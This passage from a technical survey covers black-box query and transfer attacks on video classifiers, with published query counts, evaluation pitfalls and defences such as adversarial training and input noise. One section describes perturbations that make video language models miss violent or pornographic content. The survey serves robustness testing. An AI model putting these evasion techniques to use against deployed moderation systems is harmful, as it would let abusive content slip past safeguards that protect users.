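The agent in Wang and colleagues' attack starts with the difference between two clips and removes frames until the correct label returns or it picks the same frame twice. The attack also limits the changes in each frame to its salient regions, then uses Sign-OPT. It tries 100 starting clips and keeps the one with the shortest distance to the decision boundary.

In untargeted attacks, the agent's reward and the Sign-OPT queries depend only on the top label, although the paper describes the attack as reading that label's probability too. Only targeted attacks use the probability, when further training on the clip rewards the agent for keeping the target class's probability high.

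To make the comparison fair, they ran every attack until the average change fell to 3 steps for untargeted attacks or 9 for targeted ones, with at most 1,000 updates. These are the average query counts:

| Attack, network and dataset | Opt-attack | Heuristic attack | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with agent and regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, C3D, UCF-101 | 54,314 | 49,649 | 13,306 | 4,173 |
| Untargeted, LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,012 | 12,585 | 4,945 | 2,202 |
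| Untargeted, C3D, HMDB-51 | 21,328 | 29,071 | 4,274 | 2,637 |
| Untargeted, LRCN, HMDB-51 | 24,857 | 29,340 | 4,458 | 2,704 |
| Targeted, C3D, UCF-101 | 124,768 | 198,686 | 31,640 | 12,991 |
| Targeted, LRCN, UCF-101 | 214,719 | 265,144 | 32,485 | 18,472 |
| Targeted, C3D, HMDB-51 | 43,975 | 103,051 | 24,370 | 16,067 |
| Targeted, LRCN, HMDB-51 | 40,073 | 88,081 | 24,064 | 15,742 |

The heuristic attack took more queries than plain Opt-attack in seven of the eight rows, so the advantage Wei and colleagues found mostly disappeared. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra queries to ranking and searching the frames. Different stopping rules or the use of averages instead of medians could also explain part of the disagreement.

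In every row, switching from Opt-attack to Sign-OPT reduced the number of queries by a larger factor than adding the agent and the salient regions did. Those two additions still reduced Sign-OPT's queries by between 34% and 69%. Wang and colleagues did not test them separately, so it is unknown how much of that reduction came from the agent.

The counts leave out the agent's initial training, which took an average of 17,600 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,052 for targeted ones. Wang and colleagues say that the queries saved over no more than ten attacks make up for this. Compared with Sign-OPT, it takes 2 to 11 attacks, depending on the network and dataset. A tester with hundreds of clips can ignore the training queries, but one with a single clip would do better with plain Sign-OPT.

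#### Two agents for frames and regions

Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested their attack with blur, random noise and blacked-out pixels. Across four networks and two datasets, it succeeded on 78% to 100% of clips and needed an average of 203 to 8,710 queries. Both figures varied widely by network and distortion. Against C3D on HMDB-51, for example, random noise took 320 queries on average and blur took 8,710.

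In an ablation, the region agent alone took 136 queries, the frame agent alone took 149, and the two together took 110. The average change was 17% smaller with both agents than with the region agent alone. Either agent alone therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, although no test used random frames and patches.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues also compared patches of 13 by 13 and 5 by 5 pixels, and concluded that larger patches need fewer queries but change the clip more. In their results, the larger patches changed the clip more in all eight comparisons but needed fewer queries in only four. Their other figures also warrant some caution, because the average changes reported for TSM and C3D on HMDB-51 are identical to three decimal places for each of the three distortions. One set was probably copied by mistake.

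### STDE: shrinking a patch from another video

The attacks so far aim to make small changes, at least on average. A patch attack instead replaces part of the picture completely and aims to keep that part small. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a patch attack called spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE), which needs only the model's predicted labels.

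The attacker fills rectangles in the original clip with the pixels from the same places in a target video. If the original shows surfing and the target shows billiards, pieces of the billiards video appear over the surfing. The colours come from the target video, so the attacker searches only for the corners of the rectangles and the frames that contain them.

STDE keeps 15 candidate arrangements of patches, all of which already produce the wrong label. It rates each candidate by the total area of its patches, with a small bonus if the patches overlap from frame to frame. A candidate that fails to fool the model gets an infinitely bad rating. The attacker can calculate the area without a query, so it queries the model only to check that the label is still wrong. Opt-attack also uses labels to define a quantity to minimise, but that quantity is a distance rather than an area.

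To make a new candidate, the attacker adds the difference between two other arrangements to the best one. If a corner is at position 40 in the best arrangement and at 52 and 47 in the other two, the new position is 40 + (52 − 47) = 45. The new candidate keeps a frame only if the best arrangement and at least one of the other two use it. If the best uses frames 1, 2 and 3, another uses frames 2 and 3, and the third uses frames 3 and 4, the new candidate uses frames 2 and 3.

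The attacker then adds small random shifts and switches one or two frames to keep the search from settling too early. The attacker queries the model once and replaces the worst of the 15 candidates with the new one if the new one has a better rating.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. The success rate was 100% throughout. Each cell gives the share of the clip that the patches covered, followed by the average number of queries.

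| Network and dataset | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.1%; 2,600 | 18.7%; 2,700 |
| Non-local network, UCF-101 | 0.7%; 2,620 | 9.3%; 2,820 |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.6%; 2,730 | 9.4%; 2,850 |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.1%; 1,800 | 26.1%; 8,310 |
| Non-local network, Kinetics-400 | 1.0%; 2,783 | 7.0%; 3,751 |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.1%; 2,798 | 20.0%; 3,677 |

On UCF-101, STDE's targeted attacks took barely more queries than its untargeted ones, unlike with plain NES. The targeted attacks needed larger patches instead, four to five times as large on C3D with UCF-101. The perfect success rate is not very informative without the covered area, because large enough patches would turn the original video into the target video.

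The target video's content matters. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues replaced it with random noise or blocks of solid colour, untargeted attacks needed larger patches, and targeted attacks could not find even a first set of working candidates. The choice of target video mattered much less, as ten videos from YouTube gave results similar to those from the datasets.

STDE's lead over other patch attacks is harder to judge. Its competitors were designed to use scores, but the main comparison gave all but one of them only labels. Attacks that also use scores might do better than STDE or the label-only competitors, but the comparison included only one such attack, which hides its changes in viewers' comments.

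### Changes disguised as comments

On some video sites, viewers' comments float across the picture from right to left. Chen, Wei and colleagues used these comments as adversarial patches in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*. An image-captioning model describes the first frame, and its description becomes the text of the comments. An agent then chooses each comment's position and transparency.

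The reward rises as the model's score for the correct class falls, and it drops when comments overlap. The attack tries layouts in batches of 500 and updates the agent after each batch. If several layouts in a batch succeed without overlapping comments, the attacker keeps the one that covers the least of the salient regions.

The attack fooled three networks on about 90% of the clips while covering less than 8% of the picture. In the tuning experiments, it fooled the model on 68.3% of clips with two comments and 79.2% with four, but only 73.3% with six. Overlaps are harder to avoid with more comments. The attack succeeded on 80.2% of the clips with an ordinary serif font and 67.3% with a condensed version of it.

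Jiang, Chen and colleagues reran this attack against C3D on UCF-101 with their limit of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 70.9% of the clips using scores and 59.4% using only labels. When they used STDE's search to place plain white comments, the label-only success rate was 65.3% and the average number of queries fell from 4,821 to 1,229.

That search could also run targeted attacks, but white comments made the model predict the chosen label on only 17.8% of the clips, even though they covered 23% of the picture. Text can hide or disturb what the model recognises, but it contains little that resembles another action.

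A tester who overlays comments on a video to attack a model should also place some at random. If those often change the label too, the model has a general problem with text over the picture, which can be found without a careful search.

### What "imperceptible" means in these papers

Wei et al., Yan et al. and Wang et al. all describe their perturbations as imperceptible to people. Their evidence is the average change per pixel over the whole clip and example frames. None of them tested this with viewers.

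When an attack alters only some frames, the average change over the whole clip understates how much those frames changed. In Yan and colleagues' untargeted attack on C3D with UCF-101, the average change was 2.4 steps, compared with 4.3 for Opt-attack. But their attack left 63% of the frames untouched, so the remaining frames changed by about 6.6 steps on average, more than the average under Opt-attack. A few altered frames between clean ones might also cause a visible flicker, which the average doesn't measure.

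Wei and colleagues also report an average over only the pixels their attack may change. For their full targeted attack on LRCN with UCF-101, this average was 19.9 steps, compared with 11.2 over the whole clip. The higher figure is the better guide to what a viewer might notice in the altered regions.

Anyone can see a patch taken from another video, so patch attacks can't be judged by whether the change is invisible. Jiang, Chen and colleagues instead measured how much of the clip the patches covered and how similar the result was to the original. Their similarity measures included SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical pictures. STDE scored 0.978 and the comment attack scored 0.864. STDE's higher score mostly reflects how little of the picture it altered, and SSIM doesn't measure whether a patch looks like a strange rectangle or an ordinary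 comment.

Chen and colleagues instead claim that viewers will see the comments but still understand the video, and will suspect nothing because they are used to such comments. They limit overlaps and the covered area to keep the action visible. Whether this works depends on the setting, since a floating comment is normal on a video site but would stand out in security camera footage.

A large patch may also make the "wrong" label partly correct. In the targeted attack on C3D with Kinetics-400, 26% of the clip came from a video of the target action. Jiang, Chen and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a model's prediction, and found that the highlighted area moved from the original action to the patch. The model may therefore have recognised what the patch showed. A test with viewers would have to ask which action they think the clip shows as well as whether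 they notice the change.

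## Measuring robustness and judging a reported result

Two groups can run the same attack on the same model and report very different query counts, because each chooses its own clips, perturbation bound, query budget and way of averaging. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. It is safer to make them before testing and to report the results for every clip, including those on which the attack failed.

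### The order of an evaluation

1. Set the attacker's access and goal, the perturbation bound and the query budget. If the model returns several labels for one video, define success too, since the correct label could lose first place or disappear from the list.
2. Select clips that the model classifies correctly. A clip it already gets wrong would count as a success without any attack.
3. Fix the number of frames, how the software samples them, and how it resizes and crops them. If users see one label for the whole video, attack that label and not the label of a single clip.
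4. Run several kinds of attack on the same clips with the same bound.
5. Record how many queries each attack used on each clip, and plot the share of clips fooled against the number of queries.

The budget also limits how long the test can take. With 100 clips and a budget of 60,000 queries per clip, one attack can use up to six million queries, which would take about 33 hours on a model that processes 50 clips per second.

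Selecting clips is harder when the test compares models, because each model classifies a different set correctly. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used only clips that all six of its models classified correctly. This tests every model on the same clips, but those clips are probably easier to recognise than average.

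A robustness test should include a gradient estimator such as GEO-TRAP, a random search such as Square Attack, and a transfer attack. If the API returns only labels, Sign-OPT or a similar attack can replace the attacks that need scores. A tester who has the weights should also run a white-box attack. If a query attack succeeds on clips where the white-box attack fails, either the white-box attack is badly tuned or the model's gradients are misleading. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation is a useful control.

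A badly tuned attack can make a weak model look robust. Kinfu and Vidal (2022) found in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* that attacks on video need a carefully tuned step size. Testers should tune the attack on separate clips, because tuning it on the test clips would overstate how well it works on new ones.

A clip counts as vulnerable if any of the attacks fools it. Suppose attack A fools 70 of 100 clips and attack B fools 60, including 15 that A missed. Together they fool 85, so the attack success rate against the model is 85%. Averaging the two attacks' success rates would give 65% and make the model look much safer.

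### Averages that leave out failures

Many papers average the query count over successful attacks only. In this invented example, the budget is 1,000 queries per clip:

| Clip | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 250 |
| 3 | 300 | 350 |
| 4 | 700 | failed |
| 5 | 900 | failed |
| Average over successes | 440 | 250 |
| Average with failures counted as 1,000 | 440 | 550 |
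| Total queries divided by successes | 440 | 917 |

Attack A is faster on every clip, but B looks much faster when the average covers only successes. B failed on the two hardest clips, so its average leaves them out.

The same thing happened in the targeted attacks that Jiang and colleagues ran on the recurrent network with UCF-101. By the published averages, the variant with random groups looks cheaper than plain NES, but it also failed more often. Counting each failure as the full 300,000 queries reverses the order:

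| Attack | Success rate | Average over successes | Average with failures | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 45.5% | 147,322 | about 230,000 | about 506,000 |
| Plain NES | 60.4% | 159,723 | about 215,000 | about 356,000 |
| V-BAD | 93.1% | 84,294 | about 99,000 | about 107,000 |

V-BAD still comes first when measured by total queries per success. It is nearly five times as efficient as the random groups on this measure, compared with less than twice as efficient by the published averages.

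Counting failures at the full budget makes the average depend on the budget. If attack B in the invented example had failed on the same two clips with a budget of 10,000, its average would have been 4,150 instead of 550. Comparing attacks only on clips where both succeed avoids this, but ignores the failures again.

A plot of success against queries avoids both problems. After 300 queries, A has fooled the model on three clips and B on two. After 1,000, A has fooled it on five and B on three. A reader can look up the success rate at any budget up to the one tested. In the plot Guo and colleagues published for SimBA, the version that uses wave patterns leads early on, but the version that changes single pixel values later overtakes it, so the better choice depends on the budget.

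### Medians and small samples

A few difficult clips can take far more queries than the rest. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on 1,000 images and concluded that the median represents a typical attack much better than the average does. The average is still the right figure for estimating the total number of queries, which equals the average multiplied by the number of clips.

The median can also include failures if each failed attack is counted as needing more queries than any successful one. This median doesn't depend on the budget as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. In the invented example, B's median is 350 whether the budget is 1,000 or 10,000. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the attack with random groups succeeded on fewer than half of the clips, so its median over all clips is above 300,000, more than twice the published average.

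Small samples make success rates uncertain. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, the ranges of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well.

| Clips tested | 70% observed | 100% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 96% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 99.6% to 100% |

Jiang and colleagues used 20 clips to compare the parts of V-BAD. Random signs succeeded on 95% of them and the complete attack on 100%, a difference of one clip. To compare two attacks on a small sample, a tester can run both on the same clips and count the clips on which only one succeeded, so that differences in difficulty between clips don't affect the comparison.

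Arithmetic can also reveal errors in published results. Jiang and colleagues chose one clip from each of the 51 classes in HMDB-51 and report a success rate of 96.8% for two attacks on I3D, which is impossible with 51 clips because 49 successes give 96.1% and 50 give 98.0%. The error is too small to change their conclusions, but a larger one would be a reason to ask for the results clip by clip.

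### Changes lost when the clip becomes a file

An attack on a research model usually produces the perturbed clip as an array of numbers in memory. To reach a deployed classifier, the clip has to be encoded as a video file, and software then decodes it, samples frames and resizes them. Each of these steps can remove part of the perturbation.

Rounding does the least damage to the finished clip. For example, the file stores a change of 12.75 steps as 12 or 13. Compression can do more damage because it discards fine detail that viewers barely notice, and many perturbations consist of such detail. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. In tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, cropping and resizing cut one attack's success rate from 87.5% to 24.5%, but another's only from 93.0% to 87.5%.

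Frame sampling can remove a perturbation. Suppose an attack changes frames 1, 6, 11 and 16 because the test model reads every fifth frame. A deployed system that starts from frame 3 reads frames 3, 8, 13 and 18, none of which the attack changed. Attacks that alter only a few frames are especially likely to be missed this way.

A tester should save each adversarial clip in the compressed format the system accepts, load it through the normal pipeline and check the label again. The tester should report the success rates before and after saving. A large drop means the attack works on the model but is less of a threat to the system. It does not show that the system is safe, since an attacker could compress the clip before every query and search for changes that survive compression.

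### VCR-Bench

Plinskiy and colleagues' test suite, VCR-Bench, fixes many of these choices in advance. The main tests use 100 randomly selected Kinetics-400 clips and sample the frames in the same way on every run. The software records the random seed, the settings and the result for each video. VCR-Bench includes 14 attacks, among them Square Attack and GEO-TRAP, which it lists as GradEst.

The published results cover 19 of the 30 classifiers and average over the attacks. The success rates range from 49.5% to 76.9%. These are some of them:

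| Model | Accuracy on clean clips | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| TSN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| TPN | 63.1% | 59.6% | 25.5% |
| Video Swin | 74.8% | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

Accuracy under attack is the share of all clips that the model still classifies correctly:

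$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

TSM has a much lower attack success rate than VideoMAEv2 but almost the same accuracy under attack. The attacks overturn a smaller share of TSM's correct answers, but TSM gives fewer correct answers without an attack. Someone choosing a model therefore needs both the attack success rate and the accuracy under attack.

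The model averages mix very strong attacks with very weak ones. Plinskiy and colleagues also report seven attacks separately, averaged over the models. Without a defence, five succeeded on 87.5% to 93.0% of the clips, and the other two on 9.6% and 12.6%. The model averages are typically about 65%, which is not close to the rate for any of these attacks. An attacker would use a strong one, so even the best model averages may overstate robustness.

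A tester can also learn little from them about query attacks. Neither Square Attack nor GEO-TRAP is among the seven, and black-box attacks had only 200 iterations. GEO-TRAP sends two or three queries per iteration, so it could send at most 600 in that many iterations. In Li and colleagues' untargeted attacks on UCF-101, it averaged between 1,547 and 17,716 queries, depending on the model. A low success rate after 200 iterations could therefore be due to the small budget rather than a robust model.

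The query attacks may contribute very little to the averages. The mean number of iterations is 20 or less for every model, and 20 is the limit for white-box attacks. Plinskiy and colleagues refer readers to the project's online leaderboard for results by attack, which a tester would need before drawing conclusions about queries.

Plinskiy and colleagues call the attacks targeted, but the success rates and the accuracy under attack fit the formula above, which counts any wrong label as a success. In a targeted attack, some clips would normally get a wrong label other than the chosen one and count as neither correct nor successful. The clean accuracies also include figures such as 66.91%, although a run on 100 clips can give only whole percentages. The runs behind the averages may not all have covered the same clips.

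Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends more on how a model combines evidence across frames than on its broad type. The result for TAdaFormer, which adapts its processing over time, supports this. TSN fits the explanation less well, because it has the third-lowest attack success rate of the 19 models even though it only combines the results for separate frames. The models also differ in training data, input and size, so comparing finished models can't isolate the cause.

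### Attacks that send no queries

A query attack is worth using only if it does better than an attack that needs no queries. Suppose a transfer attack fools the model on 60% of the clips on the first try and a query attack fools it on 90%. The queries add at most 30 percentage points to the success rate, and the most informative query counts come from the clips on which the transfer attack failed.

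Adversarial perturbations at first transferred poorly between video models. Wei, Chen and colleagues traced this to differences in which frames the models rely on. They removed frames one at a time from 400 clips, ranked the frames by their importance to each of six models, and found little agreement between the rankings. A perturbation made for one model may therefore concentrate on frames that have little effect on another model's output.

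The temporal translation attack computes the surrogate's gradient for the original clip and for 14 copies shifted by up to seven frames in either direction. It then realigns the gradients and averages them, giving more weight to small shifts. The resulting perturbation depends less on the exact timing that the surrogate responds to most strongly. With each pixel value changed by at most 16 steps, the attack fooled other video models on an average of 61.56% of Kinetics-400 clips and 48.60% of UCF-101 clips.

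Most of the older attacks in their tests transferred better after one large step than after ten small ones, the opposite of the usual result on images. Ten small steps seem to fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Adding temporal translation to a ten-step attack with momentum raised its success rate on Kinetics-400 from 40.60% to 63.50%. A tester who runs only a standard ten-step attack may therefore underestimate transfer.

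Public foundation models, which developers train on large, varied datasets and then adapt to particular tasks, are a newer source of transfer attacks. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack that worked across 24 video tasks without a specially trained surrogate or data from the target's field. Developers who build a classifier on a public foundation model should test it against this kind of attack, because an attacker can download the same foundation model.

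#### FeatureFool

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also removes the optimisation. The attacker takes any video, finds the frame with the most motion, and passes the video through a public classifier. The attacker then uses guided backpropagation to map the details in that frame that most strongly support the classifier's answer. A faint copy of this map is added to every frame of the clip to be altered, so it doesn't matter which frames the target model samples.

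Tang and colleagues call FeatureFool's approach unprecedented for video. Temporal translation didn't query the target model either, but FeatureFool also avoids repeated gradient steps. In tests on 100 clips from each of three datasets, it fooled C3D and I3D 70% to 74% of the time.

In those tests, the model that produced the map had the same architecture and training data as the target, and the two may have been the same trained network. If so, the attacker effectively had white-box access. The success rate was 64% to 68% when only the architecture differed and 64% to 70% when only the training data differed. Changing both at once would be closer to attacking an unknown system, but the published tests did not do this.

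The floating-comment attack described earlier used about 3,000 to 5,100 queries on average and succeeded on 70% to 76% of the clips. FeatureFool sent no queries. Tang and colleagues write that FeatureFool had the highest success rate, but the comment attack did better in three of the six comparisons. With 100 clips in each comparison, the two attacks are roughly level, so the extra queries gave the comment attack almost no advantage.

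FeatureFool's success depends heavily on the size of the change. The published PSNR values, which compare the change with the full range of pixel values, correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 8 to 9.5 pixel-value steps. The largest changes are probably well above 10 steps, since the map is strong in some places and faint in others. At a quarter of the normal strength, the success rate fell to between 19% and 30%. The I3D model was also weak on UCF-101, with 61.7% accuracy compared with 91.3% for the I3D model that Jiang and colleagues attacked. Testers who use FeatureFool as a baseline should give it the same bound as the query attacks and add a run with random noise of equal size.

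### Video language models

A video language model connects a visual encoder to a language model so people can ask questions about a video in ordinary words. It has no fixed list of labels, so the tester has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues asked two open models whether a clip contained violence or crime, or whether it contained pornography, and counted a missed detection as a successful attack.

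The test used 60 clips, 20 for each kind of content. FeatureFool caused missed detections in about 76% of cases on VideoLLaMA2 and 71% on ShareGPT4Video. These rates are meaningful only if the models recognised most of the original clips. They probably did, since two of the weaker attacks led to missed detections in only 7.5% to 20% of cases.

Some of the success rates reported for FeatureFool's competitors are doubtful. With 40 clips of violence and crime, every success rate should be a multiple of 2.5%, but two of the published rates are 24.5% and 35.5%. For one attack, Tang and colleagues give an average of 12.5% for two results of 7.5% and 10%. Such errors are too small to explain the gap between FeatureFool and its competitors, but they make the competitors' exact success rates unreliable.

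Tang and colleagues estimate that a single query attack on these models could take several hours, which makes transfer attacks the more practical test. Simple tampering is quicker still. In *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues tested 45 multimodal language models on videos with rotated, masked, substituted, repeated or dropped content. If a model fails when a few frames are missing, the tester learns little more from a carefully optimised perturbation.

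### Tests on commercial services

Public evidence about commercial services is old and mostly concerns images. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues reported that Google's video annotation service labelled videos according to an unrelated picture they had inserted at regular intervals. This was not a query attack, because the picture did not depend on the service's earlier outputs. A viewer who paused on the right frame could also see the picture.

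In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported what they describe as the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, an image-labeling service. The attack worked even though the service returned a varying number of labels, up to ten, with scores that were not probabilities, and Google did not publish the full list of possible labels. In 2019, Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on the same service but compared it with only one other attack, because some of the alternatives could have cost up to $150 per image.

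These tests showed that an attacker could fool a commercial image classifier through its public interface. Providers can replace a model or change its output at any time, so the results may not hold for current versions. A claim that a particular video service is vulnerable to query attacks, or safe from them, would need an authorised test of that service.

### Turning queries into money and time

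Guo and colleagues quote a 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 images for Google's service. The table shows what published attacks on video would cost at that price, including failures.

| Attack | Average queries per clip | Success rate | Cost per clip | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD, untargeted, I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 100% | $1.52 | $1.52 |
| V-BAD, targeted, I3D, Kinetics-400 | 54,528 | 100% | $82 | $82 |
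| GEO-TRAP, targeted, TPN, UCF-101 | 141,629 | 40.0% | $212 | $531 |
| Random groups, targeted, recurrent network, UCF-101 | about 230,000 | 45.5% | $346 | $759 |

The last column matters most to an attacker who needs one successful clip and can choose among many, because it includes the cost of failed attempts in the cost of each success. The amounts are only illustrative because they are based on old prices for images. A tester should use the service's current price and check how it bills for video.

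Billing by length can change the result considerably. A 64-frame clip at 25 frames per second lasts 2.56 seconds, so the 54,528 queries in the table's targeted V-BAD attack total almost 39 hours of video. At a hypothetical price of $0.10 per minute, that would cost $233. If the service rounded every clip up to a full minute, the same attack would cost $5,453.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. V-BAD can send the 48 queries for each gradient estimate in parallel, so its 54,528 queries take roughly 1,100 sequential steps. GEO-TRAP must wait for the results of two or three queries before choosing the next ones. Its 141,629 queries therefore take at least 47,000 steps, or 13 hours at one second per step, even if the service can handle more queries at once.

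## Defences against query attacks

A query attack requires that small changes to a clip can make the model misclassify it, that clips reach the model unaltered, that the model's outputs are precise enough to compare, and that the attacker can keep sending queries. A defender can interfere with any of these conditions. Researchers have tested most of the defences below only on still images, and they have tested few of the defences designed for video against query attacks.

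### Training the model on adversarial clips

Adversarial training teaches the model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. An attacker can still search for adversarial examples, but fewer exist within the perturbation bound. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks of adversarial training: it lowers accuracy on clean clips, protects poorly against attacks not used in training, and takes a lot of computation because the trainer has to keep generating new adversarial clips.

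*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training for video anomaly detection, in which a model scores each part of a surveillance video for how abnormal it looks. The training labels usually indicate only whether a video contains an anomaly, not where. The standard loss therefore uses only the highest-scoring part of each video. An attack on that loss is weak because it leaves the other parts almost untouched, so training against it gives little protection.

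FrameShield first trains a model in the standard way and uses the model's predictions to label each 16-frame chunk. Some of these labels are wrong, so FrameShield also creates synthetic anomalies with exact labels by distorting an object in a normal video and moving the distortion along a curve. It then trains the model on adversarial versions of every chunk.

Nafez and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal frame a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The first figure in each cell covers the whole test set, and the one in brackets covers only the videos that contain an anomaly.

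| Test | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.1% (50.9%) | 80.2% (60.1%) | 78.9% (64.4%) |
| White-box attack, 1,000 steps | 77.2% (30.0%) | 78.7% (53.4%) | 76.2% (60.2%) |
| NES | 84.2% (44.5%) | 79.8% (58.1%) | 78.4% (64.1%) |
| Bandit attack | 83.5% (43.9%) | 79.3% (57.7%) | 77.9% (63.8%) |

The same white-box attack reduced seven earlier detectors to 12.1% or less. Against FrameShield, the two query attacks lowered the overall score by at most 1.6 percentage points. But Nafez and colleagues do not report the query budget or any result for an undefended model under the same query attacks. The small drops could therefore come from the defence, a small query budget or the very tight bound.

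That bound was half a pixel step, which is one-twentieth of what Li and colleagues allowed GEO-TRAP and too small for an ordinary video file to record. On the ShanghaiTech dataset, raising the bound to one step during training lowered the score without any attack from 95.4% to 68.1%. The method has not yet been shown to work at the bounds used in research on query attacks.

FrameShield also scores lower than the best undefended detectors on clean videos, by about 8 points on four of the five datasets and 1.6 on the fifth. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap. In a direct comparison on ShanghaiTech with exact frame labels, adversarial training lowered the clean score from 98.1% to 95.4% and raised the score under attack from 2.1% to 90.1%.

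### Changing the clip before classification

A service can rotate, crop, blur or compress a clip before the model receives it. The perturbation then no longer lines up with the pixels it was meant to change, or loses some of its fine detail. The model needs no retraining, but it also has to recognise every ordinary clip in its altered form.

Plinskiy and colleagues tested six such changes in VCR-Bench. These are the shares of clips that the models still classified correctly after four of the seven attacks, averaged over the models:

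| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 67.0% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 61.8% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| Frame shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 67.2% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% |

I-FGSM is the basic white-box attack, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction of the gradient's sign. Rotation was the best defence against it, but the models still misclassified 86% of the clips. The temporal median, which replaces each pixel with the median of its values in neighbouring frames, slightly increased the error rate. It may blur the motion that the model needs while preserving any part of the perturbation that persists from frame to frame.

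The table doesn't give accuracy on clean clips with each defence applied. The StAdv results give some indication of it, because this attack did little damage even without a defence. Under StAdv, blur and the temporal median each lowered accuracy by about five points, and rotation lowered it by 3.5.

None of the seven attacks is a query attack, and the results probably don't apply to query attacks. As with compression, a query attacker can search for a perturbation that survives a fixed rotation, because the scores the model returns already include the rotation's effect.

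Random transformations make an attacker's search harder, because the same clip can produce different scores each time. One such transformation, temporal shuffling, is specific to video and puts the frames in a random order. It lowers accuracy more when the model relies more on frame order. Shuffling has no effect on a model that averages its predictions for separate frames, so it doesn't protect that model. On a gesture dataset such as Jester, it would destroy much of the information that distinguishes the classes.

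### Adding noise to each query

A simpler random defence adds a little noise to every clip before classification. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this defence on images against eight query attacks. They found that even small noise neutralised most of the attacks, and that the defence needed one added line of code and no retraining.

The finite-difference formula shows why. The defender adds fresh noise $\nu v_1$ and $\nu v_2$ to the two queries in a NES pair, $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$, where $\nu$ sets the size of the noise. If the loss is roughly linear over these distances, the attacker measures

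$$\frac{\ell(x+\sigma u+\nu v_1)-\ell(x-\sigma u+\nu v_2)}{2\sigma} \approx u\cdot g+\frac{\nu}{2\sigma}\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot g .$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. The second is pure error, and dividing by a small $\sigma$ makes it large. Its typical size is $\nu/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$ times that of the slope. To get an equally good gradient estimate, the attacker therefore needs about

$$1+\frac{\nu^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

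times as many queries, as long as the number of directions is small compared with the number of values in the clip.

The factor is 1.5 if the noise and the attacker's distance are equal. It rises to 51 if the noise is 0.01 (about 2.5 pixel steps) and $\sigma$ is 0.001, the value Jiang and colleagues used in untargeted attacks. Their plain NES attack on I3D with UCF-101 would then need about 590,000 queries instead of 11,571, well over their limit of 300,000. The factor doesn't depend on the number of values in the clip, so the argument should hold for video as well as images, although neither this study nor the next one tested it on video.

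Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) also concluded in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's distance determines how well the defence works. When both were 0.01, NES almost never failed. Small noise therefore works against an attack with its usual settings but can be nearly useless against one that takes larger steps.

Larger steps also make the attack fail more often, because the loss is no longer close to linear over longer distances. On ImageNet, raising the distance from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for the bandit attack. The defender aims to add more noise than the attacker can match without losing accuracy.

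Averaging the answers to repeated queries doesn't reduce the total number of queries an attacker needs. Repeating each query $M$ times divides the variance of the error by $M$ but takes $M$ times as many queries per direction. The total number of queries is then multiplied by $M+\nu^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is never less than the factor for using a new direction each time. Qin and colleagues likewise found that averaging had a limited effect.

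Adding random noise lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and more noise lowers it further. Qin and colleagues reduced this loss by fine-tuning the model on noisy images, which let them use more noise. They also combined random noise with adversarial training, which raised accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1% compared with adversarial training alone.

### Purifying the clip with a diffusion model

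A diffusion model generates pictures or video by starting from noise and removing it step by step. A purification defence adds enough noise to the input to cover the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to rebuild a normal-looking clip for the classifier. Purifying each frame separately is slow and ignores how the frames relate to each other.

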